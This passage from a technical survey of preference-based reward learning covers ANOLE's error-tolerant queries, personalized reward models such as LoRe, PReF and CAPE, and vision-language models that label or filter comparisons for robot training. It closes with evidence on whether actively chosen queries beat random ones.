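Hejna and Sadigh's method has to train a policy on the adapted reward, but ANOLE already has a policy for every candidate, so the robot can start as soon as the person finishes answering. However, ANOLE assumes that only the reward changes from task to task, so it can't adapt to a robot or a surface that behaves differently from those in its training.

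If the person never made a mistake, the program could find the right candidate by repeatedly halving the pool. It would choose a pair for which half of the candidates predict A and half predict B, then discard the half that the answer contradicts. Ten such queries would reduce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates to one.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Halving the pool fails badly when people make mistakes, because a single wrong answer permanently discards the right candidate. Mathematicians have studied this problem as the Rényi-Ulam game. One player thinks of something, and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that a certain share of the answers may be false. In ANOLE, the person answers the questions and the program guesses z. The preference predictor turns each comparison into a yes-or-no question about z, since every candidate either agrees with the person's answer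 or doesn't.

To choose questions in this game, Ren and colleagues use a quantity that Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in 1968 for communication over noisy channels. Let K be the total number of queries, E the number of wrong answers to allow for, k the number of queries so far and m the number of answers that a candidate has mispredicted. The candidate's Berlekamp volume is

volume = Σ C(K − k, j), for j from 0 to E − m

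where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. The volume counts the ways in which the remaining answers could go wrong without exceeding the limit, if this candidate were the right one. A candidate with more than E mismatches has a volume of zero.

With ten queries and at most two wrong answers, every candidate starts with a volume of 56, because there is one way for all ten answers to be right, ten ways for one to be wrong and 45 ways for two to be wrong. After one query, a candidate that matches the answer has a volume of 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. A candidate that does not match is allowed only one more mismatch, so its volume is 1 + 9 = 10.

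| Mismatches so far | Before any query | After one query | After two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| 1 | – | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | – | – | 1 |

Each query divides a candidate's volume between the two possible answers, so the two parts add up to the volume before the query, as in 56 = 46 + 10, 46 = 37 + 9 and 10 = 9 + 1. The same holds for the total over all candidates, so the best a query can guarantee is to halve that total. ANOLE draws 100 random pairs of segments, calculates the total volume each answer would leave, and picks the pair whose larger total is smallest.

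Suppose there are 18 candidates, with a total volume of 18 × 56 = 1,008. If nine predict A and nine predict B, either answer leaves 9 × 46 + 9 × 10 = 504. For the second query, each candidate that agreed with the first answer counts for 46, and each that disagreed counts for 10. A good second pair would have five of the nine agreeing candidates and three of the nine disagreeing ones predicting A. The total would then fall to 254 if the person chose A and to 250 if they chose B.

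The volume also limits how many candidates ten queries can separate. To leave only one possibility, the queries must reduce the total volume to 1. Ten perfect halvings can do this only if the total starts at 1,024 or less. Since 1,024 / 56 is 18.3, the pool can hold at most 18 candidates, compared with 1,024 if there were no errors. Allowing for two mistakes therefore uses up most of the information in the answers, since four error-free answers could separate 16 candidates.

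Ren and colleagues use this formula to set the size of the pool. Eighteen candidates are few for tasks that vary continuously. Even if they were evenly spread over all the directions a robot can walk in, neighbouring candidates would be 20 degrees apart. ANOLE draws them at random, so some gaps will be wider.

### Ten noisy answers in simulation

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six benchmarks in which simulated robots had to run forwards or backwards, match a target speed, head in a given direction or reach a given place. They allowed each method ten queries per task and ran it eight times on each benchmark. A simulated teacher compared the true returns of the two segments in each query, and the researchers reversed each answer with 20% probability.

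With the same kind of candidates, ANOLE performed much better than choosing pairs at random or by plain binary search, which ignores any candidate with a mismatch when it chooses the next pair. Without errors, binary search did as well as ANOLE, so Berlekamp's volume helps only by making the search tolerate mistakes. Errors also worsened ANOLE's results, but much less than binary search's. ANOLE's lead over the other methods grew as the error rate rose to 30%.

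The volume allows for two errors, but when each of ten answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, three or more are wrong about a third of the time. In those cases the formula no longer guarantees anything, although the right candidate can still have the fewest mismatches.

ANOLE's advantage also depends on people making careless mistakes about easy pairs, which is the kind of error Ren and colleagues designed it for. In another test, the teacher made mistakes mainly on close calls, like one of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref*. ANOLE, binary search and random pairs then did about equally well, because the pairs were usually easy to tell apart and the teacher hardly ever erred. Random pairs probably did as well as the others because ten reliable answers are more than enough to choose among 18 candidates. Ren and colleagues also tried ANOLE with a human participant, who made fewer errors than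 the 20% teacher.

The remaining comparison was with an older design that has no pool, in which a neural network estimates z directly from the answers. Kate Rakelly and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 for tasks in which the agent still receives rewards, and Ren and colleagues modified it to use comparisons. It did worse than ANOLE's pool even when the pool was used with random pairs, and adding errors to the network's training data didn't close the gap. Ren and colleagues suggest that the network couldn't effectively translate two-way answers into information about the task.

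### When people differ in one number

A network that estimates z can work well when there is less to find out about the new task. *Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) treats each new user of a service as a new task. The service sends each question either to a small, cheap language model or to a large, expensive one, and people disagree about how much a better response is worth. The user sees both responses with their prices and picks one. A network turns each choice into ten numbers, and each of the ten is averaged over all the choices to give z, so the order of the choices makes no difference.

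In the main experiments, simulated users differed only in the weight w that they gave to quality:

value of a response = w × quality − (1 − w) × price

Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 1, the large model's response has a quality of 0.9 and a price of 0.8, while the small model's has 0.6 and 0.1. A user with w = 0.8 values the two responses at 0.56 and 0.46 and picks the large model. A user with w = 0.5 values them at 0.05 and 0.25 and picks the small one. The break-even point is w = 0.7, so a single choice shows whether the user's w is above or below 0.7.

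About six choices were enough for good performance. After 18, the router agreed with the ideal decision about 86% of the time and improved little with further choices. The small number is unsurprising, because Zeng and colleagues used ten levels of preference, and four error-free answers are in principle enough to distinguish them. They also tried a non-linear formula for value, but it too had only one number that varied between users. Tests on unfamiliar data changed the users' questions but not the kind of preference.

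### A person as a mixture of shared rewards

Preferences between the responses of a chat assistant vary in more ways than this. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model, which gives every user the same score for a response. Training a separate model for each user would take far more comparisons than one person is likely to make. Several recent methods instead describe a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that all users share:

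reward for user i = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the score that one base reward gives to a response, and the weights are specific to each user. Early work on active querying used the same linear formula, but with features that researchers chose by hand. Here, a neural network learns the features from other people's comparisons.

Suppose one base reward favours detail and another favours brevity. Response A scores 2 for detail and 0 for brevity, and response B scores 0.5 for detail and 1 for brevity. A user with weights of 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for brevity gives A a total of 1.4 and B a total of 0.65, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 68% chance that this user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are 0.4 and 0.9, and the chance is 38%. Only the weights differ between the two users. In practice, the learned base rewards have no names and may not match any quality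 a person could describe.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from recommendation systems. A film recommender can use a table with a row for every user, a column for every film and ratings in the cells. If a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings, a program can fill in the missing cells from a small number of known ones. A similar table for language models would need a column for every possible response to every prompt, which is far too many to list. LoRe therefore replaces the columns with a network that computes the base rewards for any response. The simplest version leaves a pretrained reward model unchanged and adds one trainable layer that outputs several scores instead of one.

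During training, LoRe fits the base rewards and the earlier users' weights together. For a new user, it keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only that user's weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. With two base rewards, a single number between 0 and 1 is therefore enough to describe a new user.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same sum but allow any weights. Training the base rewards from a random start gave unstable results, so their method, PReF, first extracts the main patterns from a table of which users preferred which responses. PReF also penalizes large weights, because doubling every base reward and halving every weight gives the same predictions, so the data alone don't determine the scale of the weights.

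PReF chooses its questions, too. It estimates how uncertain each direction in the space of weights is from the curvature of the loss, much as Cercola and colleagues do for the last layer of a neural network. If every query so far has varied only one base reward at a time, the uncertainty about a weight is proportional to

1 / √(β + Σ p(1 − p) d²)

where the sum runs over the queries so far, d is the difference between the two responses on that base reward, p is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Suppose β is 1 and a user has answered twelve queries whose responses differed by 1 on the first base reward and not at all on the second. If the answers were evenly split, p is 0.5 and the sum for the first weight is 12 × 0.25 = 3. Its uncertainty is then 1/√4 = 0.5, while that of the second weight is still 1.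 The next query should vary the second base reward. PReF doesn't search for such a pair in a fixed collection. It has the language model write two responses that differ in the most uncertain direction.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough to determine a user's weights. With users simulated by language models, the method outperformed a standard reward model after five answers. In a test with real people, users preferred the personalized responses to the default responses of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. Because the reward is a weighted sum, existing techniques can steer the language model towards a user's preferences as it generates text, without retraining it for each user.

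### Learning where the weights should start

With only a few answers from a new user, that user's weights won't move far from their starting values. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore trains the starting weights the way MAML trains a whole network. The inner update takes one step using 10% of an earlier user's training data, and the outer update uses the other 90% to improve both the starting weights and the base rewards. A new user's answers change only that user's two weights.

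The outer update also gives extra emphasis to users whom the adapted model still predicts badly. It multiplies each user's test loss L by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ) / γ))

where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users in a batch from the easier half, and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the emphasis changes. If τ is 0.7, a user with a loss of 1.2 gets a multiplier of 0.73 and a user with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.27. The easier users still count, only less. Moving the threshold so that it separated the hardest 10% of users from the rest made the results worse, even for the worst-served users.

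The experiments used two collections of human judgements. In both, half of the people served as earlier users and half as new ones. The first collection, PRISM, contains people's conversations with language models and their choices between responses. The researchers kept 1,287 users, with an average of six conversations each, and set aside half of each user's data for testing, leaving about three conversations per user to learn from. In the second collection, 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. The methods learned from 100 or 150 comparisons for each earlier annotator and from 50 for each new one.

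The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users. The results in the Reddit column are for 100 comparisons per earlier annotator. All five methods build on the same pretrained reward model. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a network to turn a user's earlier comparisons into a latent vector.

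| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, unchanged | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| One trained model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 |

Most of the improvement over the pretrained model came from training on the right kind of data, which benefits every user equally. Personalization added 0.7 percentage points on PRISM and 1.2 on the Reddit summaries. The best results, 65.2% and 69.6%, make the method look more effective than it is because they used a newer pretrained reward model that was already more accurate.

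On PRISM, with only three conversations to learn from per person, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling without its meta-learning both scored 63.1%, worse than a single model for everyone. Both fitted each person's weights from an ordinary starting point. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons per new annotator, LoRe beat the shared model. Bose and Xiong's team had reported that LoRe generalized better to new users than earlier methods, but here VPL beat it on PRISM. Each team tested its own method against rivals, so neither ranking is certain.

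Using two base rewards was slightly better than one, and adding more made no noticeable difference. People may differ in many other ways that a few conversations can't reveal, or that aren't needed to predict choices between these particular responses. The study only tests how well choices can be predicted. It doesn't train a language model on the personalized rewards, so it can't show whether users would notice a gain of about one percentage point.

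FSPO, which Anikait Singh and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the language model itself to adapt its responses to a person's preferences, without a reward model. According to *One Adapts to Any*, it combines meta-learning with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. Omitting the reward model saves a stage of training, but a personalized reward model can also score responses from other language models.

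### Asking people what they want

If a few numbers describe a person, a system can estimate them by asking direct questions instead of using comparisons. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks about named qualities, such as whether the user wants a conversational tone. The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or expresses no preference. With six possible answers, each question can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for a comparison. A question usually provides less than its maximum, because each simulated user had preferences about only two to four of the 15 qualities.

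Their method, CAPE, needs fewer questions because it learns which preferences tend to occur together. It trains on data from earlier users who stated a preference on every quality. CAPE represents each new user by a latent vector. After each answer, it updates a probability distribution over this vector by Bayes' rule, which changes its predictions for all the other qualities. In one example, a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, so CAPE predicts that this user probably likes formality and next asks about formal definitions. If a user wants a conversational tone, it asks about humour instead. It chooses questions by information gain or by how uncertain each answer is, whichever works better on validation data.

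The researchers tested CAPE with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. After a user had given five answers, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote a response to fit the predicted profile. The same model then scored how well the response matched the user's true preferences. A response written with no information about preferences scores 0 on their scale, and one written with the complete true profile scores 100. Averaged over the four subjects, CAPE scored 80.8, compared with 68.5 for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

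A more informative baseline gives every user the average preferences of earlier users, without asking any questions. It scored 75.5, so the answers to CAPE's five questions added about five points, and the gain appeared in all four subjects. Without the learned links between preferences, CAPE's score stayed close to this baseline however many questions it asked. The choice of questions mattered less, since five chosen questions worked as well as six random ones.

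CAPE has about 12,000 trainable parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language model trained to ask questions. That model was trained with the same amount of information about users' preferences, but it received only a score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. On the mathematical problems, it ended up asking every user the same questions. CAPE's advantage depends on having complete profiles and a fixed list of qualities, so it can't detect a preference that isn't on the list.

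### When the reward lies outside the space

All these methods need fewer answers because they assume that the new reward resembles some combination or variation of earlier ones. If that assumption is wrong, more answers will reduce the uncertainty about the few numbers but can't remove the error the assumption causes. Suppose a user likes humour, and the base rewards measure only detail and formality. Two responses with the same scores for detail and formality get the same total whatever the weights are, so the program predicts a 50% chance that the user will choose either one, even if the user always picks the funnier one.

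LoRe also can't represent some users because it only allows non-negative weights. If every base reward scores A above B, so does every weighted average of them, and LoRe will predict that every user prefers A. PReF can represent a user who prefers B because it allows negative weights, but this gives it a larger space of weights to search.

Preferences outside the space can also be mistaken for preferences inside it. The small model in Zeng and colleagues' routing problem can run on the user's own computer. The router would treat someone who always picks it for privacy as someone who cares about price. If a cheaper model became available over the internet, the router might well send that person's private questions there. Zeng and colleagues name privacy and speed as preferences to add in future work.

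ANOLE can sometimes detect that no candidate fits. A total volume of zero means that every candidate has exceeded the permitted number of mismatches, so either the person made more errors than expected or the task isn't in the pool. But this warning would rarely appear with a full pool. With up to two errors allowed in ten answers, each of the 18 candidates is compatible with 56 of the 1,024 possible answer sequences. If the queries were close to ideal, the candidates would together cover nearly all the sequences (18 × 56 = 1,008), including the answers of a person who wanted something quite different. Ren and colleagues also draw candidates only from the regions of the training tasks, because the policy might behave unpredictably elsewhere, but this rules out tasks unlike the earlier ones.

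None of these studies directly measures how much less accurate predictions are for people the space doesn't fit. The nearest evidence is in *One Adapts to Any*, where Meta Reward Modeling did worse than guessing for the 10% of new PRISM users it predicted worst, with only 37.9% accuracy. The extra emphasis on hard-to-fit users helped very little, since the figure was 37.2% without it.

Some of this poor result may be due to chance, because the researchers used test results to identify the worst-served users, and each PRISM user had few test comparisons. If a model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, chance alone would leave the worst tenth at about 37%. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish users the space fits badly from users whose few test choices happened to go against the prediction.

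A larger space can lower accuracy for such users. When the researchers replaced the two base rewards with a single network and let each user's answers change all of it, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.8%. Accuracy for the worst tenth of users also fell slightly, to 37.2%. Three conversations were too few to identify a user's preferences among the wider range that the full network could represent.

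## Letting pretrained models supply most of the judgement

A latent task variable or a reward model pretrained on earlier tasks helps only if the new task resembles those tasks. Text and images from the internet cover far more situations, so a model pretrained on them can usually tell an open door from a closed one, even without training on that particular door. A person would then only have to correct the pretrained model's mistakes, instead of teaching the reward model what "open" looks like. The pretrained model can answer every comparison, answer only the easy ones, or write reward functions that produce different behaviours for the person to choose among.

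### A model that answers every comparison

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put a vision-language model, which reads images and text and responds in text, in the person's place in *PEBBLE*'s loop. Someone writes a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". The program then repeats these steps:

1. The agent practises, and the program stores images of what happens.
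2. The program draws random pairs of images and asks the model to describe each one and compare how well they achieve the goal.
3. In a second request, it gives the model this description and asks which image is better. It discards the pair if the model finds no clear difference.
4. The program fits the reward model to the answers and relabels the replay buffer.

Splitting the question into two requests gave better results than a single request on three of four tasks. Asking for comparisons also worked better than asking for scores from 0 to 1. When the pretrained model scored images of the drawer, it probably gave most of them 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

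The seven test tasks were balancing a pole, three from Meta-World, and three involving cloth, rope or a glass of water. The vision-language model, rather than people, answered all the queries, between 500 and 20,000 per task. On every task except folding a cloth, the agent did at least as well as one trained on comparisons from a simulated teacher.

Measured against the true reward, the model gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task, and its accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. But the researchers made the Meta-World tasks easier for the model by making the robot transparent in the images, adjusting the camera and starting the gripper close to the object. A single image can't show how an object moved, so *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) shows the model the first, middle and last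 frames of each segment.

Large models aren't fast either. A later study reports about five seconds per query for a similar set-up. At that rate, 20,000 queries sent one at a time would take about 28 hours. That is no faster than a person, although the queries can run unattended.

### Passing uncertain pairs to a person

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefVLM, which uses a smaller and much faster kind of model called an embedding model. It turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when an image fits a sentence. The similarity between each frame and the task description serves as a rough reward, and the segment with the higher total is labelled as preferred. Agents trained on these labels alone had no meaningful success, so PrefVLM needs a way to find the wrong labels.

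It does this by comparing each label with the reward model's own prediction. Let P be the probability that the reward model gives to the segment that the embedding model prefers. Then

conflict = −log P

- If the conflict is low, the program keeps the label.
- If it is above 6.9, which means that P is below 0.001, the program assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- If it lies in between, the pair joins a pool from which the program draws queries for the person.

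The lower limit is more lenient early in training. If it were 1, the program would keep every label with P above 0.37, and a pair with P = 0.2 would join the pool.

The person's answers train both the reward model and two small layers added to the embedding model, so each correction can change later labels for similar pairs. The added layers also learn to predict which action led from one image to the next, which helps them adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

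PrefVLM allows up to 30,000 labels per task. A person gives 1,000 of them, 250 at the start and 750 for pairs in the uncertain pool, and the embedding model supplies the other 29,000. At four seconds an answer, the person works for 67 minutes. The right comparison is with *PEBBLE*, which needed 2,000 human labels, or 2.2 hours, to do as well, rather than with the 33 hours a person would need to answer all 30,000 queries. The 29,000 machine labels therefore saved 1,000 human ones, or about one for every 29.

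These results cover five Meta-World tasks with five runs each. Ghosh and colleagues call the 1,000 labels in each run human feedback, but they describe no participants, and 25 runs would have required 25,000 answers, so the labels probably came from a simulated teacher. A thousand queries is also not especially few, since Hejna and Sadigh's method, after pretraining on other tasks, learned to close a window with 200 queries about shorter segments.

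*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents ROVED, the same team's next version. On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched *PEBBLE* with about half as many queries in most cases, and with 80% fewer for opening a drawer. When it started from an embedding model already corrected on a related task, it needed as few as 2,500 queries to match *PEBBLE* with 25,000. However, each query budget was the smallest with which *PEBBLE* succeeded more than half the time, so a method could match *PEBBLE* and still fail often.

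The researchers compared the embedding model's rewards with true progress in five expert attempts at each of two tasks. After correction, the rewards followed progress more closely and no longer dropped abruptly near the end. ROVED can also send its uncertain pairs to a large vision-language model instead of a person. On the tasks where the researchers tried this, it halved the number of queries to the large model, from 20,000 to 10,000, with no loss of performance.

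### Choosing among rewards that a language model writes

In-context preference learning, or ICPL, asks the person to compare the finished behaviour of trained agents. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, use a language model that can write code:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes six reward functions.
2. The program trains an agent on each function and makes a video of the result.
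3. The person picks the best video and the worst.
4. The language model receives the two corresponding reward functions, with a record of how their parts changed during training, and writes six new ones.
5. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winning videos.

Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49.

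The researchers compared ICPL with PEBBLE, SURF and an updated version of the 2017 method on nine simulated tasks. They also had the language model write 30 reward functions without feedback and counted the best result. The table shows the five tasks they later gave to real people. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale. Each score is the best of several attempts.

| Task | *PEBBLE*, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, simulated teacher | ICPL, real people |
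|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

ICPL beat *PEBBLE* with about 300 times fewer queries. But on every task in the table except Ant, ICPL had most of its lead without any feedback, so that part came from what the language model had already learned about robots and code. The real volunteers' choices added a smaller improvement, and Yu and colleagues claim one on only three of the five tasks.

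Preferences mattered more when the goal was hard to put into code. In one test, a volunteer taught a simulated humanoid to jump like a person. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground over one that got off the ground by lifting one leg first. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback.

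Although the method needs few queries, each round trains six new agents, so the person waits several hours between choices. The method also needs the simulator's code, and it can't help when a video doesn't show whether the agent is doing the right thing. For this reason, the researchers ran no human trials with a robot dog that had to follow random commands.

*CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth et al., 2026) uses human choices in a similar way on a real humanoid robot. A vision-language model proposes several sets of step-by-step rewards for each recorded attempt. CLIFT keeps the sets whose totals best match 100 human comparisons and trains a reusable reward model on them. The robot packed a box, inserted a bottle into a carrier and passed a plate from one hand to the other. After two rounds of practice, each with 100 attempts per task, its success rate was close to 100%. The 100 comparisons were a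 small part of the human work, because people also recorded two hours of demonstrations for each task.

### Reward models for unfamiliar robot tasks

A reward model trained on enough robot videos might need no human comparisons for a new task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models on about 45,000 scored videos, each with a task description. It then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples whose task descriptions hadn't appeared in training. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and the paper compared these ratings with reference ratings that people had checked.

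The larger of the two new models was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.67 levels, compared with 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5, a general model from 2025, and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics. The researchers then used different sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were new to the reward models. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

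| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey (%) | Open a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward | 50 | 80 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |

The person marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so RoboReward replaced at least 86 human judgements per task. The success rate with RoboReward was 25 percentage points lower than with human judgements on the first task and 10 points lower on the second.

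*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts, which are hard to score for progress. It generates comparisons automatically from over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, without asking people to judge them. A success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video that fits the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one that is partly rewound. In six unfamiliar scenes, the model was 32% better than earlier reward models at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

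*TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress without robot-specific training, using the probabilities a pretrained model gives to pieces of text. On six real-robot tasks, weighting the training data by this reward raised success to as much as 10 out of 10, where plain imitation reached 7. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) reports gains of up to 10 percentage points over earlier methods on two navigation tasks outside its pretraining data.

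Few of these studies count the human queries saved, because they mostly compare one automatic reward with another. There is also little evidence on how much a general reward model improves after a few human comparisons. *CLIFT*, which uses 100 comparisons, comes closest. Robo-Dopamine, another general model, also adapts to each new task, but according to Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues it uses a demonstration and an image of the goal.

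### Mistakes that repeat

The main objection to all these methods is that a pretrained model's errors may be systematic. Suppose a judge prefers the better of two segments 75% of the time and errs at random. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to many such answers still scores the better segment higher, by log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. But if the judge always prefers the worse segment, perhaps because a robot hand in front of a closed drawer makes it look open, more labels make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

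In *RL-VLM-F*, the model did worst on images that showed nearly equal progress, where a wrong answer seems to do little harm. Other errors are more worrying. Chen and colleagues warn that vision-language models used without adaptation err in a consistent direction, rewarding visible progress and missing poor execution. In the *RoboReward* tests, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 levels on one collection of videos and 1.37 on another. The errors are clearly concentrated in some collections, but these averages don't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

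PrefVLM provides the most direct evidence. When Ghosh and colleagues kept its filter but removed the human labels, the agent still learned poorly. The reward model had learned the embedding model's errors, so the filter accepted labels with the same errors.

The reply is that people can check the labels most likely to be wrong, and that one correction can fix a repeated mistake in many places. ROVED's results support the second claim. When ROVED used the human answers to train only the reward model and left the embedding model uncorrected, success rose at first and then fell. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. In both studies, checking random pairs did worse than checking uncertain ones, but the random version also dropped the filter that removes bad labels, so these tests don't show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

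Like ensemble disagreement, the filter misses mistakes that the embedding model and the reward model share, so no person reviews those pairs. The 250 answers at the start reduce this risk because both models learn from them. Checking a random sample of the accepted labels would show how many shared mistakes remain, but neither method does this.

A vision-language model's stated confidence may not help, since *DAPPER* (2025) found that such models are often overconfident when choosing between videos. *SPEAR* (2026) instead learns to predict which pairs a vision-language model will be able to tell apart, and favours pairs that are both distinguishable and informative. This avoids wasting queries on pairs for which the model would give no preference. It doesn't catch confident wrong answers, and it steers away from pairs that look alike, such as a gentle grip and a slightly too firm one, where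 a person's judgement may be most useful.

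## Does choosing the questions beat asking at random?

Like PrefVLM's test, some other tests change several things at once, which helps explain why researchers still disagree about whether active querying works. Those who design selection rules report clear gains, as in the mini-golf experiment. But Hejna and Sadigh write that active methods are "not significantly more data efficient than random sampling in practice". They rely on studies from other areas of machine learning, and experiments on learned rewards have had more mixed results.

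### Mixed results on robots

*PEBBLE* compared three ways of drawing pairs from the replay buffer: at random, by ensemble disagreement and by answer entropy. Both uncertainty measures beat random selection on Quadruped, with 1,400 queries and ten runs, but neither did on the walker or a simulated cheetah, which are easier to train.

Hejna and Sadigh compared questions chosen by disagreement with random ones on Meta-World, using their pretrained reward models. Choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. These results support active querying more strongly than their general claim does, and their method uses disagreement by default. When real people answered, though, Hejna and Sadigh added more random questions because the two clips in a disagreement query often looked identical.

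The difficulty of the task may explain part of this pattern. If the robot touches the drawer handle in 5% of the stored segments, only about 10% of random pairs include such a segment. In the other pairs, the robot never reaches the handle, so a rule that finds the useful 10% could save many queries. Once the robot touches the handle in half of its segments, 75% of random pairs include one, and a selection rule helps much less.

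The rule for choosing questions also matters. In *OPRIDE*'s test, choosing by disagreement did no better than choosing at random, but choosing questions whose answers were likely to affect the agent's behaviour did far better. All three rules were applied to the same stored behaviour, so better questions were available than the ones chosen by disagreement.

### Questions about behaviour the agent has left behind

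One reason may be that a question can improve the reward model without helping the agent. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot trying to pick up blocks. The program chooses a question that leads the person to teach the robot not to harm people, which is a sound lesson but doesn't help it learn to grip a block.

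*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested *PEBBLE* on a task in which a point had to cross a square to reach a goal. It compared random queries, disagreement queries and queries about the agent's latest behaviour. Random and disagreement queries mostly concerned places that the current policy seldom visited, a problem the paper calls query-policy misalignment. The agent learned considerably better when the queries were about its latest behaviour.

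The remedy is to draw queries at random from a short list of recent trajectories, usually the last ten. If each trajectory has 1,000 steps and the agent has practised for 500,000 steps, those ten make up 2% of the replay buffer. Two segments drawn at random from the whole buffer would have only a 0.04% chance of both showing recent behaviour.

Hu and colleagues built this idea into a method called QPA and tested it with a simulated teacher and five runs per task. QPA did better than PEBBLE and SURF on all six walking, running and standing tasks, and the results on three manipulation tasks also favoured it. PEBBLE and SURF chose queries by how much three reward models disagreed, whereas QPA used one reward model and drew queries at random from the recent list.

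QPA makes two changes besides how it chooses queries. It takes half of each batch for training the value network from recent behaviour, and it cuts each judged pair into several shorter ones. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to *PEBBLE* one at a time, choosing queries from recent behaviour helped on its own, but full performance also required the new training batches. In a more direct test, they kept the rest of QPA but drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer, and performance fell on the locomotion tasks.

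These results suggest that random questions about relevant behaviour can beat carefully chosen questions about irrelevant behaviour. This fits the definition of a query's value, under which a query is valuable only if it improves behaviour.

Misalignment can't explain every case where choosing by disagreement fails. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system learned only from fresh behaviour, so according to Hu and colleagues it shouldn't have had this problem. Yet choosing by disagreement still made its performance worse on some tasks. Recent behaviour can also be a poor source of questions. If an agent repeats the same Pong volley endlessly, its latest clips will all look alike. Hu and colleagues reply that searching the old clips would turn up better behaviour only by chance. An exploration bonus like RUNE's could help by adding new behaviour to the recent clips.

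### What theory promises

For simple rewards, researchers can prove how many queries are enough. The usual assumption is a linear reward with d features. According to Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, earlier guarantees for choosing comparisons of a language model's responses typically have the form

error ≤ constant × d / √T

after T queries. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries, and so does doubling the number of features. These guarantees cover the hardest case that the assumptions allow, so many real problems should need fewer. They also treat each response as a single choice, which leaves out a robot's problem of learning where its actions will lead.

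Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee that adapts to how hard the particular problem is. Their program has a fixed list of pairs, and its goal is to predict correctly which side the person prefers in every one of them. Let m be the difference in true reward between the two sides of a pair, and p the Bradley-Terry probability that the person picks the better side. In the simplest case, where each pair tests a different feature,

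answers needed for a pair ≈ constant × 1 / (p(1 − p) m²)

multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of pairs and the certainty required. After n answers, the program knows m to within roughly 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). It can be sure which side is better only when this error is smaller than m, and solving for n gives the formula.

With m = 1, p is 0.73 and the fraction is about 5. With m = 0.1, p is 0.525 and the fraction is about 400, so the close pair needs around 80 times as many answers. Noise has a similar effect because, in the Bradley-Terry formula, less reliable judgment is equivalent to smaller differences. If a small difference is halved, the pair needs about four times as many answers.

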